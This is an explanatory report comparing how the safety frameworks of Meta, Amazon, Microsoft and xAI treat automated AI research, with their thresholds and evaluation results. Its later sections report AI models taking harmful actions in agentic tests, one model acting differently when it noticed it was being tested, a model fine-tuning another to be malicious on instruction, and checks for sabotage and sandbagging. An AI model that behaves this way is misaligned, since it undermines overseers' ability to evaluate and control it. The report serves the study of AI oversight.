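# Automated AI research in frontier safety frameworks: what Meta left out, and how Amazon, Microsoft and xAI compare

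## What does it mean for a safety framework to leave out automated AI research?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the severe harms its most capable models could help cause, describes how it will test for them, and states what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the best in existence. Nearly all frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and most cover cyberattacks. About half also cover automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D), in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI, with little or no human work. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) had thresholds only for cyber, chemical and biological harms. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out in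 the same month, February, and each also had a threshold for automated AI R&D.

The frameworks began as voluntary company policies, and a company can rewrite its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses them as a point of reference. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. So which risks a company includes in its framework matters more than it did when the first frameworks appeared.

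### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most companies wrote theirs later, after two governments had asked for them. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more companies joined later.

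In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains why several frameworks came out within days of one another. Meta's is dated 3 February. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all say in their frameworks that they wrote them in response to the Seoul commitments.

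The commitments are fairly specific about the form of a framework. A company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, give examples, and check how close its models have come. If no mitigation can keep a risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. But the commitments don't list the risks a framework must cover. Each company decides which dangers are severe, and it may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore leave out automated AI research without breaking the promise it made at Seoul. Whether the omission was wise depends on how dangerous automated research is.

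### From a named risk to a decision

Companies use different terms, but most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence: a named risk, a capability threshold, an evaluation, safeguards, and a decision to release or halt. The section of Amazon's framework on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is an easy example to follow.

The named risk is that a model could guide someone malicious in making and using such a weapon. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. A model reaches it if its instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon counts only uplift, the usual term for help beyond what published research or an internet search already provides.

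Amazon then evaluates the model using automated benchmarks, attempts by specialists to provoke dangerous behaviour (red teaming), and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. It first tests the model's maximum capabilities. If the model has crossed the threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests again to see whether they work. Some safeguards stop users from accessing the dangerous capability, for example by training the model to refuse or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Others protect the model's weights, its numerical parameters, against theft. Senior executives then review the results and make what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision" on deployment.

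Microsoft and Meta add steps. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering on any model that it expects to be at the frontier, or that took more than 10^26 computing operations to pre-train. Only the models that stand out go on to deeper tests. Microsoft rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation before anyone outside the company can use it. Meta has three risk levels, and it releases a model at moderate, withholds it at high, and stops developing it at critical.

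A company can promise to halt deployment of a model without promising to halt its development. In its March 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight and for halting development in seven. Meta and Microsoft had both, Amazon had only those for deployment, and METR found neither in xAI's draft. A promise that covers only deployment may be tolerable for biological weapons, where the main worry is what outside users do with the model. It is harder to accept for AI research, because the most likely user of an automated researcher is the company that built it.

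If a company's framework does not name automated AI research as a risk, it sets no threshold for it, and so requires no tests, safeguards or decisions about it. The company may still run such tests on its own initiative. Meta, for example, writes that its framework does not reflect all of the evaluations it conducts. But outsiders then have no published threshold to compare the results with, and the company has made no promise about how it will respond to them.

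### What counts as automating AI research

OpenAI's first framework, which METR quotes, gave the concrete example of a model that can "autonomously identify and validate a 2x compute efficiency improvement". Such an improvement is a change in training method that achieves the same performance with half the computing. To find one, a researcher has to think of a promising change, write the code, train small models with and without it, compare them, and then check that the gain holds in a larger model, where many such gains disappear. A model that did all of this without human direction would be doing automated AI R&D.

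Many kinds of AI assistance with research fall short of that. METR observed that by early 2025, language models could already generate training data, design reward functions (the scoring rules that steer a model's training) and write ordinary code. In such cases a person still chooses the question and judges the answer. There is no natural boundary between this kind of assistance and full automation, and developers have set their thresholds at different points and measured them in different units.

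In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared in March 2025, the lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. The upper threshold was based on growth in effective training compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. A model would cross the upper threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold; Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000. Google DeepMind's lower threshold was a substantial acceleration of AI progress over the 2020–2024 rate, such as a doubling. Its upper threshold was a model that can automate the whole research pipeline at a price competitive with people who use AI tools.

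METR points to two public benchmarks, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, that test AI agents on machine learning engineering, but a score on these tasks does not translate directly into a rate of progress at a company. A developer that adopts a threshold for AI research still has to work out how to tell when a model has crossed it.

### Whether it needs a threshold of its own

One reason for a threshold, according to METR, is that automated research could make AI capabilities, including dangerous ones, grow or spread faster than developers can provide oversight and safeguards. A reassuring biology test from the spring is little help if a much stronger model exists by the summer. The danger can also arise before any release, because a model that speeds up research does so during internal deployment (use inside the company that built it). Google DeepMind took this seriously enough that its February 2025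 framework recommended stronger protection against theft for models at its AI research thresholds than for models at its CBRN and cyber thresholds.

One argument against a separate threshold is that faster research is not itself a harm. Halving the cost of a training run hurts nobody, and automated research could bring many things people want sooner, as Amazon says in the passage that sets out its threshold. On this view, automated research matters only when it produces a model that helps someone build a weapon or attack a network. A developer that tests every new model for those abilities will find them, whether people or machines did the research. A separate threshold would then hold back useful models because of a danger that the existing tests already cover.

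The argument against covering automated AI research holds only if tests for the listed harms keep up with the models, which the other side doubts, and if the list is complete. The list may be incomplete if one serious danger is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. A test of biological knowledge will not detect that. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the things from which loss of control may emerge. Someone who accepts that connection has a reason to monitor AI research even if every weapons test finds no danger.

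### Three treatments, and how common each is

Some safety frameworks treat automated AI research as its own risk category, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Others treat it as a level or capability within another category, such as a model's general ability to work without supervision. The rest do not list it among their risks. A framework counts as leaving out AI research if it has no category or level for it, even if the phrase appears elsewhere in the document.

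As of February 2025, Amazon made automated AI R&D one of its three categories. Microsoft included it in a category called "advanced autonomy", where full automation of AI research was the critical level. Meta left it out of its risks and mentioned it only once, in a clause about how to prepare a model for testing. xAI's draft had two categories, malicious use and loss of control. METR's comparison records no threshold for AI research in that draft, so on METR's reading xAI left it out too. Loss of control has since become a risk area in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and a category in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

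METR's March 2025 edition is the closest in time to these documents. METR gives no total for AI research, but its table of risks and the thresholds it quotes show that six of the twelve policies had a threshold for it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) and Amazon gave it its own category, while OpenAI and Microsoft included it in a broader autonomy category. Meta, xAI, G42, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no threshold for it. By comparison, eleven of the twelve policies covered biological or chemical weapons in some form.

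Half is probably too low a baseline for judging Meta, because METR found capability thresholds of any kind in only nine of the twelve policies. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Of the nine companies that set thresholds, all but Meta, xAI and G42 had one for AI research. In December 2025 the count was still six of twelve. The only change in how the policies treated AI research was that OpenAI had moved it from "model autonomy" into its own category, "AI self-improvement".

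METR came up with the idea of such policies, and Amazon thanks it for feedback on its framework, so it is not a detached observer. But its comparison consists largely of quotations from the policies, so readers can check the count against the companies' own words. Of the policies without a threshold, METR singles out Meta's, noting that Meta did recognise automated AI research as an important capability but treated it as something to allow for when assessing other abilities rather than as a threat in itself.

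## Why did Meta leave automated AI research out in 2025, and what changed in 2026?

Meta did not explain in its 2025 framework why it set no threshold for automated AI R&D. The general reasons it gave for keeping its list of risks short, and the way it defined its terms, make the omission fairly easy to understand. But Meta could still have included such a threshold, since in April 2026 it added a test for AI research under almost the same rules about which risks qualify.

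### How the 2025 framework worked

In its February 2025 framework, Meta took what it calls an outcomes-led approach, choosing a set of catastrophes to prevent and working back to the capabilities that could cause them. Some other developers start with a capability, such as writing malware, and set a level at which it becomes dangerous. Meta's framework had six outcomes, three of them in cybersecurity: the takeover of a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage. The other three involved chemical or biological weapons.

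Meta described at least one threat scenario for each outcome, a course of events that could be enough to produce it, and gave examples of the enabling capabilities a model would need. In the fraud scenario, a model runs a confidence scam from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market. It has to plan many steps ahead and use websites and software without help.

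Meta first tested whether a model had the enabling capabilities. If it lacked them, training continued. If it had them, Meta tested further whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Such a model was at the critical level if Meta could not mitigate the risk. A model that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario was at the high level, and anything less was moderate. Meta set no numerical limits for uplift because it thought the science of evaluation was too weak to support them, and it left the judgement to experts and senior managers.

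The "uniquely enable" standard is demanding and suits AI research badly. Suppose Meta had listed runaway AI research as a threat scenario, then built a model as good at research as two competitors' models. The research could have sped up without Meta's model, so the model would probably not have counted as critical. Listing AI research in the 2025 framework might therefore have had little effect at the top level.

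### The reasons Meta gave, and one it implied

Meta wrote that its approach let it concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. It did not name those risks in that sentence, so it is only an inference that Meta had automated AI research in mind. The reason is also weaker than it looks, because Meta stressed that the outcomes it did list were beyond its models' current abilities and that it had included them because of its threat modelling. If a novel biological weapon belonged on the list before any Meta model could help make one, AI research could not be left off merely because Meta's models could not yet automate it.

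Meta's other stated reason, that it wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone", better explains the omission. Automated AI R&D is a capability, so someone who starts from outcomes will ask what catastrophe it leads to. The 2025 framework had no outcome, such as loss of control, that Meta could link it to.

The definitions suggest a further reason, which Meta did not state. In 2025 it defined a threat scenario as a description of how "threat actors" might achieve a catastrophic outcome, so every scenario needed someone who used a model to do deliberate harm. A research team that lets a model design its successor is not a threat actor, even if the successor turns out to be uncontrollable, and this danger therefore did not fit the definition. That explains the omission better than any judgement about how likely automated research was. In the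 2026 version, Meta includes threat actors in the definition only "as relevant".

This is consistent with the main text's single mention of automated AI R&D, in the clause about preparing a model for testing. Meta calls it an enabling capability there but doesn't connect it to any threat scenario. Autonomy comes up only in the cybersecurity scenarios, as the ability to carry out an attack or a scam unaided. The research plans at the end of the document cover evaluations, mitigations and the monitoring of open models after release, but not autonomy or AI research.

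### The four criteria applied to AI research

Meta considered only risks that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It has not published an assessment of automated AI R&D against these four criteria, so any such assessment is a reconstruction, and its result depends on which outcome one tests. One outcome to test is that a model does most of a company's research, much stronger models start to arrive every few weeks, the safety team can't test them properly, and the company deploys one that people can no longer control.

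To count as plausible, a risk needs a causal pathway to the catastrophe and at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate. For automated AI research, the pathway is easy to describe. Testers can simulate its early part by giving a model research tasks, but nobody can simulate the later part, in which the resulting models outpace a safety team and then escape control. In early 2025 Meta could have rejected the risk for that reason, or accepted it because the criterion requires only one scenario that testers can simulate.

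The catastrophic criterion requires large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm. Faster research alone does not meet it, but permanent loss of control over powerful systems does. Critics and defenders of the omission could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether automated AI research meets the criterion, because critics judge the loss of control it could lead to, while defenders judge the faster research itself.

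A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources. Automated AI R&D fairly clearly meets this test, since no tool available in February 2025 could run a frontier research programme without people. A company could already develop models faster than it can test them for safety by hiring more researchers or buying more computing power, but hardly at the speed and cost that the scenario assumes.

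The hardest criterion to meet is that the impact must be felt immediately or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A speed-up in research meets neither condition, because it builds over months and a company can slow down once it notices the speed-up. But in the 2026 version, Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose control and "cannot feasibly regain" it, which meets the second condition by definition.

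Automated AI R&D fails at least two of the four criteria as an outcome in its own right, but arguably meets them all as a step towards loss of control. Meta kept all four criteria in 2026 and reached a different result. It changed only the "net new" criterion, which now uses a world without general-purpose AI as the baseline. Under the old wording, a harm that existing AI models already made possible might no longer have counted as new. That change can't explain the omission, because no AI model in early 2025 could automate AI research. The criteria allowed Meta to leave AI research out but did not require it to.

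### What version 2 added

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the 2025 document and added one risk domain, loss of control. Meta departs from its usual method for this domain because it thinks many of the catastrophes that might follow a loss of control are unforeseeable. Instead of trying to list them, it identifies two means of control that would have to fail first: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. A footnote assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system ceased to perform as intended. Without that assumption, losing the ability to evaluate a model would not meet the catastrophic criterion.

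Meta lists autonomous AI R&D under the failure of evaluation. In the threat scenario, AI development speeds up until new capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can test for them. The enabling capability is completing tasks representative of a researcher's work in advancing AI, consistently and without help. This worry is fairly narrow, because the scenario would not occur if testing sped up as much as research did. Meta has acknowledged elsewhere that faster AI progress could also improve evaluations and defences.

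Meta says it chose the two means of control because it found, through research and threat modelling, that many routes to loss of control involve them. Meta recorded the new domain in the change log at the end of the document but gave no reason there for adding it in 2026 rather than in 2025.

Two changes to the risk levels matter for AI research. First, a model now reaches the high level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it is a material factor. A model that is only one of several capable of speeding up research could meet that standard, but probably would not have met the old one. Second, the critical level now also covers a model whose continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, which might well include a model that helps to build its successor.

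Meta has softened the consequences of reaching the upper risk levels. At the critical level, "stop development" became "develop with mitigations", and at the high level, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The old rule was less strict than "stop development" suggests. Meta would pause development, look for mitigations and check whether any other barrier still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it could add a new threat scenario to the framework and move the model down to high. The new text still makes further development conditional on validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which, read strictly, also means a pause until the safeguards work. But in the table that sets out the levels, Meta asks only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and it decides what is acceptable. More models should reach the upper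 levels than before, and Meta has more room to continue when they do.

Meta also pays more attention to internal use. It writes that loss of control may be about as likely when it uses a model internally as when it releases one. It promises to assess this risk regularly and to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". When Meta releases a model, it publishes a preparedness report describing the model's tests and safeguards. A model that Meta used only to do research, and never released, might not have such a report.

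### How the AI research test works

Meta tests for autonomous AI R&D in two stages. The first, the capability checkpoint, tests whether a model can autonomously and consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work two hours or more. It includes no research tasks. It is meant to rule models out with little testing, since a model that can't complete ordinary programming tasks of this length is unlikely to be able to run a research programme. A model that falls short at every loss-of-control checkpoint is rated moderate or lower and needs no specific safeguards. Meta gives no pass rate for "consistently", but in a related passage it refers to success "in most cases", which suggests more than half.

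A model that passes goes on to what Meta calls enhanced evaluation, where either of two conditions is enough: the model can autonomously complete research tasks representative of the work of a senior research engineer who improves AI at Meta, or AI progress accelerates substantially beyond historical rates. If Meta finds that the model would substantially contribute to the scenario, it does more threat modelling and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, before it chooses between high and critical.

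Historical rates of progress are a difficult baseline. Meta said that Muse Spark, the model it unveiled in April 2026, could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). It credited this to nine months of work by its team on model architecture, optimisation and data. If ordinary research can produce gains of that size, it is hard to tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI systems have taken over the work.

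A footnote in the framework describes a way to measure acceleration. Meta would look at several areas of ability, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge and how well AI agents complete long tasks. In each area, its models would have to saturate, or more or less exhaust, at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period, each within six months of its public release. Suppose researchers publish one mathematics benchmark in January and another in October. Mathematics would meet the test if Meta's models saturated the first by June and the second by the following March. Meta would then look for the same pattern in the other areas.

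This test is concrete, and outsiders could apply much of it. But a model can saturate an easy benchmark within six months even when progress hasn't accelerated. The test also requires "the model" to saturate the benchmarks, so if Meta's models trailed its competitors', it could miss an acceleration elsewhere. By the time the model has saturated two benchmarks in several areas, the acceleration might be a year old. The condition about a senior engineer's work should give an earlier warning, if Meta tests for it.

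### What Meta found when it tested its own models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, contains the first results under the new framework. Meta reasoned that a model could outpace its evaluations only if it had strong engineering skills, needed little oversight, and did AI research faster and better than human researchers or existing tools. Meta tested for this with three benchmarks. The first was the hard part of SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of software tasks that take a person more than an hour. The second was MLE-Bench, which uses machine learning competitions in which models can earn medals against human entrants. The third was AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks taken from machine learning papers. The model gets no starting code and has 24 hours to match the best published result. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives results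 for the next model on two of these three benchmarks.

| Measure | Meta's indicative threshold | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard tasks solved | about 50% | 42.9% | 57.1% (24 of 42) |
| MLE-Bench, medal rate | 60% | 15.8% | no score in the AI research assessment |
| AIRS-Bench, tasks on which the model beat the human result | none given | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
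| AIRS-Bench, average score (1.0 matches the best human results) | none given | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The earlier model's 42.9% on the software tasks means it solved 18 of 42, and the later model crossed the threshold by solving six more. Meta used tasks of over one hour, although the framework refers to two-hour tasks, and for Muse Spark 1.1 it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once. Both choices make the threshold easier to reach than the framework's wording suggests. Muse Spark 1.1 may therefore not have met the checkpoint as written, but Meta read the unclear rule cautiously and ran further tests.

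Meta concluded from those further tests that Muse Spark 1.1 still could not reliably run key research tasks over a sustained period, and kept its loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower. The AIRS-Bench results support that conclusion, since the model fell short of the human results on 13 of 20 tasks. Meta also notes that the model trails or only matches competitors on several coding and long-task benchmarks, but this is less relevant because a model can be behind its competitors and still be good enough to speed up research. The results come from general benchmarks, and Meta doesn't present any of them as a sample of its own senior engineers' work. Its assessment of AI acceleration doesn't include a result for the benchmark-saturation test. The July assessment also leaves out MLE-Bench, the benchmark on which the April model had been furthest from the threshold.

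The April MLE-Bench result was hard to interpret. Meta gave Muse Spark 24 hours for each task, but it submitted its work after about four on average. A different scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, might have kept it working longer. Meta measured OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 18.6% on the same tasks, while OpenAI had reported 23.3%, and Meta attributes the gap to the scaffold. Meta also suspected that two other competitors' models had scored well partly by recalling winning solutions. It acknowledges that such benchmarks measure isolated, well-defined tasks rather than the sustained work that would accelerate AI research. Meta was less guarded in a blog post, writing that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to pose such risks.

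Meta also tests whether a model is inclined to misbehave, because a model that is a capable researcher is more dangerous if it deceives its developers. For models that reach the checkpoint, the framework's example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, and harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on Agentic Misalignment. The April model took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just within the limit. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 95.7% on honesty and took harmful actions in 1.1% of cases. However, Meta found that in about 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs, the model remarked that it was being tested, and that it behaved significantly differently in those runs than in the rest. The 1.1% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

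Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Muse Spark for Meta, examined a different danger in AI research, the sabotage of other models. In an unmonitored sandbox, it told Muse Spark to fine-tune another model to behave maliciously. Meta reports that Muse Spark completed several short tasks of this kind. Because Muse Spark was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it would do this unprompted. Meta listed the result among emerging risks and did not use it to set the model's rating.

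Meta has since released other versions of Muse Spark. Muse Spark Contemplating has several agents work together and reasons for longer, both of which could help with research. Meta says in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that it ran a targeted subset of the earlier evaluations on this version. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September 2026. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) says Meta reported a score of 75.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks that Meta had also used in its July assessment of AI research. Two days after the release, the score was not yet on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so it rested on Meta's own measurement.

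## Do Amazon, Microsoft and xAI leave it out too?

Of the three, only xAI leaves it out. Amazon and Microsoft each had a threshold for automated AI R&D in February 2025, when Meta had none, though they made different promises about what they would do once a model reached it. xAI published five versions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026, and none has a threshold for AI research.

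### Amazon's threshold and the danger behind it

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has three "Critical Capability Thresholds", for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI R&D. A model reaches the AI R&D threshold when it can replace human researchers and develop and deploy frontier models without them. Amazon limits this to frontier models that will pose severe risk, for example by speeding up the development of enhanced CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods.

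Amazon explains the danger in much the same way, saying that automated research could speed up the development of models that pose enhanced CBRN, cyber "or other severe risks". The other severe risks could include loss of control, but Amazon doesn't name it. Amazon therefore accepts much of the argument against a separate threshold, which is that research matters because of the weapons and attacks it leads to, but sets one anyway. Meta could have reasoned the same way in 2025 and named AI research as an enabling capability for the catastrophes it already listed, without adding loss of control to its framework.

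Amazon's threshold is very high, and it has no lower threshold to give early warning. A model that did 90% of its researchers' work would not reach the threshold, even if research at the company had become several times faster.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model publicly if it crosses the threshold. If Amazon trained such a model and kept it for its own researchers, it would probably know the model had crossed the threshold, because it evaluates models during training as well as before release. The testing team would have to report the result to senior leaders, and Amazon would have to protect the model's weights against theft. But Amazon has not promised to stop its researchers from using the model to build the next one. Its safety measures, such as training the model to refuse, are meant to keep users from drawing out the dangerous capability after deployment, whereas its own researchers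 would want that capability.

### What Amazon found when it tested Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) reported how the company's most capable multimodal model did against all three thresholds. The tests for AI research were RE-Bench and a set of simulations in which several AI agents work together or compete. Each RE-Bench task gives an agent a goal, a limited computing budget and partly written code, which the agent must edit and run by itself.

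The paper has no overall RE-Bench score. Instead, it describes Nova Premier's work on three tasks:

- **Repairing a damaged model.** The test's designers had corrupted the part of a 480-million-parameter language model that turns words into numbers. Nova Premier worked out from error messages that the model had 13 layers rather than 12, rebuilt it and copied the undamaged weights across. The version it submitted crashed during scoring.
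- **Speeding up a training script.** The script had to run faster on four H100 processors without changing the resulting model. Nova Premier tried sensible things, such as doubling the batch size, but the paper gives no score for the outcome.
- **Rebuilding a language model from a short list of permitted operations.** After some crashes, Nova Premier produced a model that ran. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 7.84, roughly the same as that of the model it had started from.

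METR reviewed this part of the evaluation for Amazon. It read the full transcripts of six tasks, rescored the submissions by hand, and concluded, more bluntly than Amazon's own researchers, that every solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference solution. It thought more runs would almost certainly confirm that Nova Premier could not drive fully automated research.

The simulations instead tested how safely the model behaved. In each of 100 rounds, one AI agent invented a scenario with a complex research goal, and several copies of the model under test tried to reach it. A panel of other models scored their behaviour from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe), checking for problems such as unsafe use of tools or attempts to get round safeguards. The panel flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents for review, with at least one flagged in 56% of the scenarios. The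 figures for Nova Pro, an earlier and weaker model, were 17.4% and 33%.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that Nova Premier is capable of more complex interactions and so has more chances to do something the judges will flag. It may also be less careful, and the paper has no test to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers add that none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold. This is true but not very informative, because the AI research threshold concerns what a model can do, and bad behaviour in a simulation could not cross it.

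METR searched the simulation logs for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task), and found none. Amazon's content filters were on during these trials, so METR recommended repeating some of them with the filters off to rule out sandbagging, where a model appears less capable than it is. METR concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold, and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change that.

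The verdict is convincing because a model that can't produce a working repair is far from being able to replace Amazon's researchers. The evaluation would be much less useful for a model closer to the threshold, since Amazon does not say what result on RE-Bench, or on anything else, would count as crossing it.

Amazon applied the same threshold to a later model, Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, report its results on the same three tasks. It failed to repair the damaged model. By trial and error, it eventually found a valid way to speed up the script. In the language-model task, it kept redesigning the model without training it. METR again concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross the threshold. This time, Amazon had also given METR information that put an upper limit on the delay between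 the model's first internal use and its public release. METR said that this and other information made it more confident that the tests did not severely understate the current risk. The delay matters because a test at release comes too late if the company has already been using the model for research for months. Amazon's framework sets no limit on the delay, and the paper doesn't state how long it was.

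Amazon promised in February 2025 to revisit its framework at least once a year. The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation, from January 2026, still cites the original text, which appears to be the latest version.

### Microsoft's four levels of autonomy

Microsoft put AI research at the top of a scale of "advanced autonomy", which measures how much work a model can do without help. The lower levels cover ordinary office and software work.

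| Level | What the model can do by itself | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour | Deployment under its normal responsible AI rules |
| Medium | Software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with a person stepping in when complex errors arise | Deployment under its normal responsible AI rules |
| High | General tasks worth several days of human work, including recovery from complex errors; or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and mitigations, plus security against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
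| Critical | The entire AI R&D pipeline, at a fraction of human labour costs and with a major acceleration of research | Further review and mitigations, plus the highest level of security |

This gives Microsoft the early warning that Amazon lacks. A model reaches the high level when it codes as well as an expert, well before it can run a research programme. The critical level is about as demanding as Amazon's threshold and adds a condition on cost, but it covers faster AI research even if the resulting models aren't dangerous.

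Microsoft sets the same deployment requirements at the high and critical levels, but its security requirements differ. It expects critical models to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. It admits that effective security for such models still needs more work.

Microsoft must bring a model rated high or critical down to medium or low before release, and if it cannot mitigate a risk sufficiently, it will pause development as well as deployment. On paper, this addresses the problem of internal use. It is less clear how it would work for AI research. Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it is unlikely to train its best coding model to refuse to write code. The other measures it lists, such as monitoring users and releasing a model in stages, leave the model as capable as before,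 yet Microsoft requires the model's capabilities to be rated low or medium after mitigation. It does have some latitude, because its assessment may consider safeguards around the model and how much the model adds to existing tools.

Microsoft's method of choosing which models to test also had a gap. Only models with "frontier capabilities" went on to the deeper assessment. In 2025, Microsoft defined the term as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, such as software engineering, or performance beyond the frontier in most general abilities. If a competitor had already built an automated researcher, a Microsoft model that only matched it might not have qualified. Meta's "uniquely enable" standard had a similar weakness. Microsoft dropped its definition in 2026 and did not replace it.

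Amazon and Microsoft wrote their frameworks mainly for models they develop themselves. Microsoft's also covers other companies' models if Microsoft fine-tunes them substantially. Neither framework clearly applies to a company that automates its research with an unmodified model it has bought.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft's February 2026 version has the same four levels, word for word. It adds two tracked capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation (strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale). In its change log, Microsoft describes the revision as a one-year update following the completion of the EU Code of Practice, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53).

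Neither addition has any levels yet. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for loss of control before deployment and how much risk to accept. Its definition of loss of control mentions "self-reinforcing mechanisms" by which a model might undermine human control. These could include a model improving itself, though Microsoft does not say so. Microsoft keeps AI research under autonomy, whereas Meta put it under loss of control in 2026.

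The laws also changed which models Microsoft tests and when. Its general benchmarks now cover any model subject to the frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act and the two state acts, and any model that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing used for the base model. In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now promises to do so only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, and says this follows emerging industry standards. This is a step backwards for tracking models' ability to do AI research, because a model may get better at research when engineers improve the tools around it. Microsoft still runs the general benchmarks at least every six months, so it has some chance of noticing such an improvement.

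### What xAI wrote about AI research

xAI's first version, the *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* of 10 February 2025, covered only future models not yet in development. xAI reissued it almost unchanged ten days later. xAI planned an update within three months, but the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced it in December, and the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

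All five versions cover malicious use and loss of control. The four from 2025 also mention AI research, once each and in nearly the same words. xAI lists, among the information it "may publish", the share of code or of pull requests (proposed changes to code) that its models generate inside the company, "or other potential metrics related to AI research and development automation". It sets no level at which such a figure would cause concern. The June 2026 version omits that line. None of the five versions mentions self-improvement. METR's reading of the draft was therefore right, and it holds for the later versions too.

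The line about code was still the closest thing xAI had to a test for automated research. If the share of a company's new code written by its models rises from a tenth to nine-tenths, that is some evidence that its research is becoming more automated. People may still choose every experiment and check every result. But unlike a test before public release, the figure measures what happens inside the company.

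### What xAI measures for loss of control

xAI's main measure is MASK, the honesty benchmark that Meta also uses. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The example limit in the drafts was lying in less than 50% of cases, and in August 2025 this became xAI's actual condition for deployment, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2". xAI kept it in December. For comparison, its limit for answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry was less than 1 in 20.

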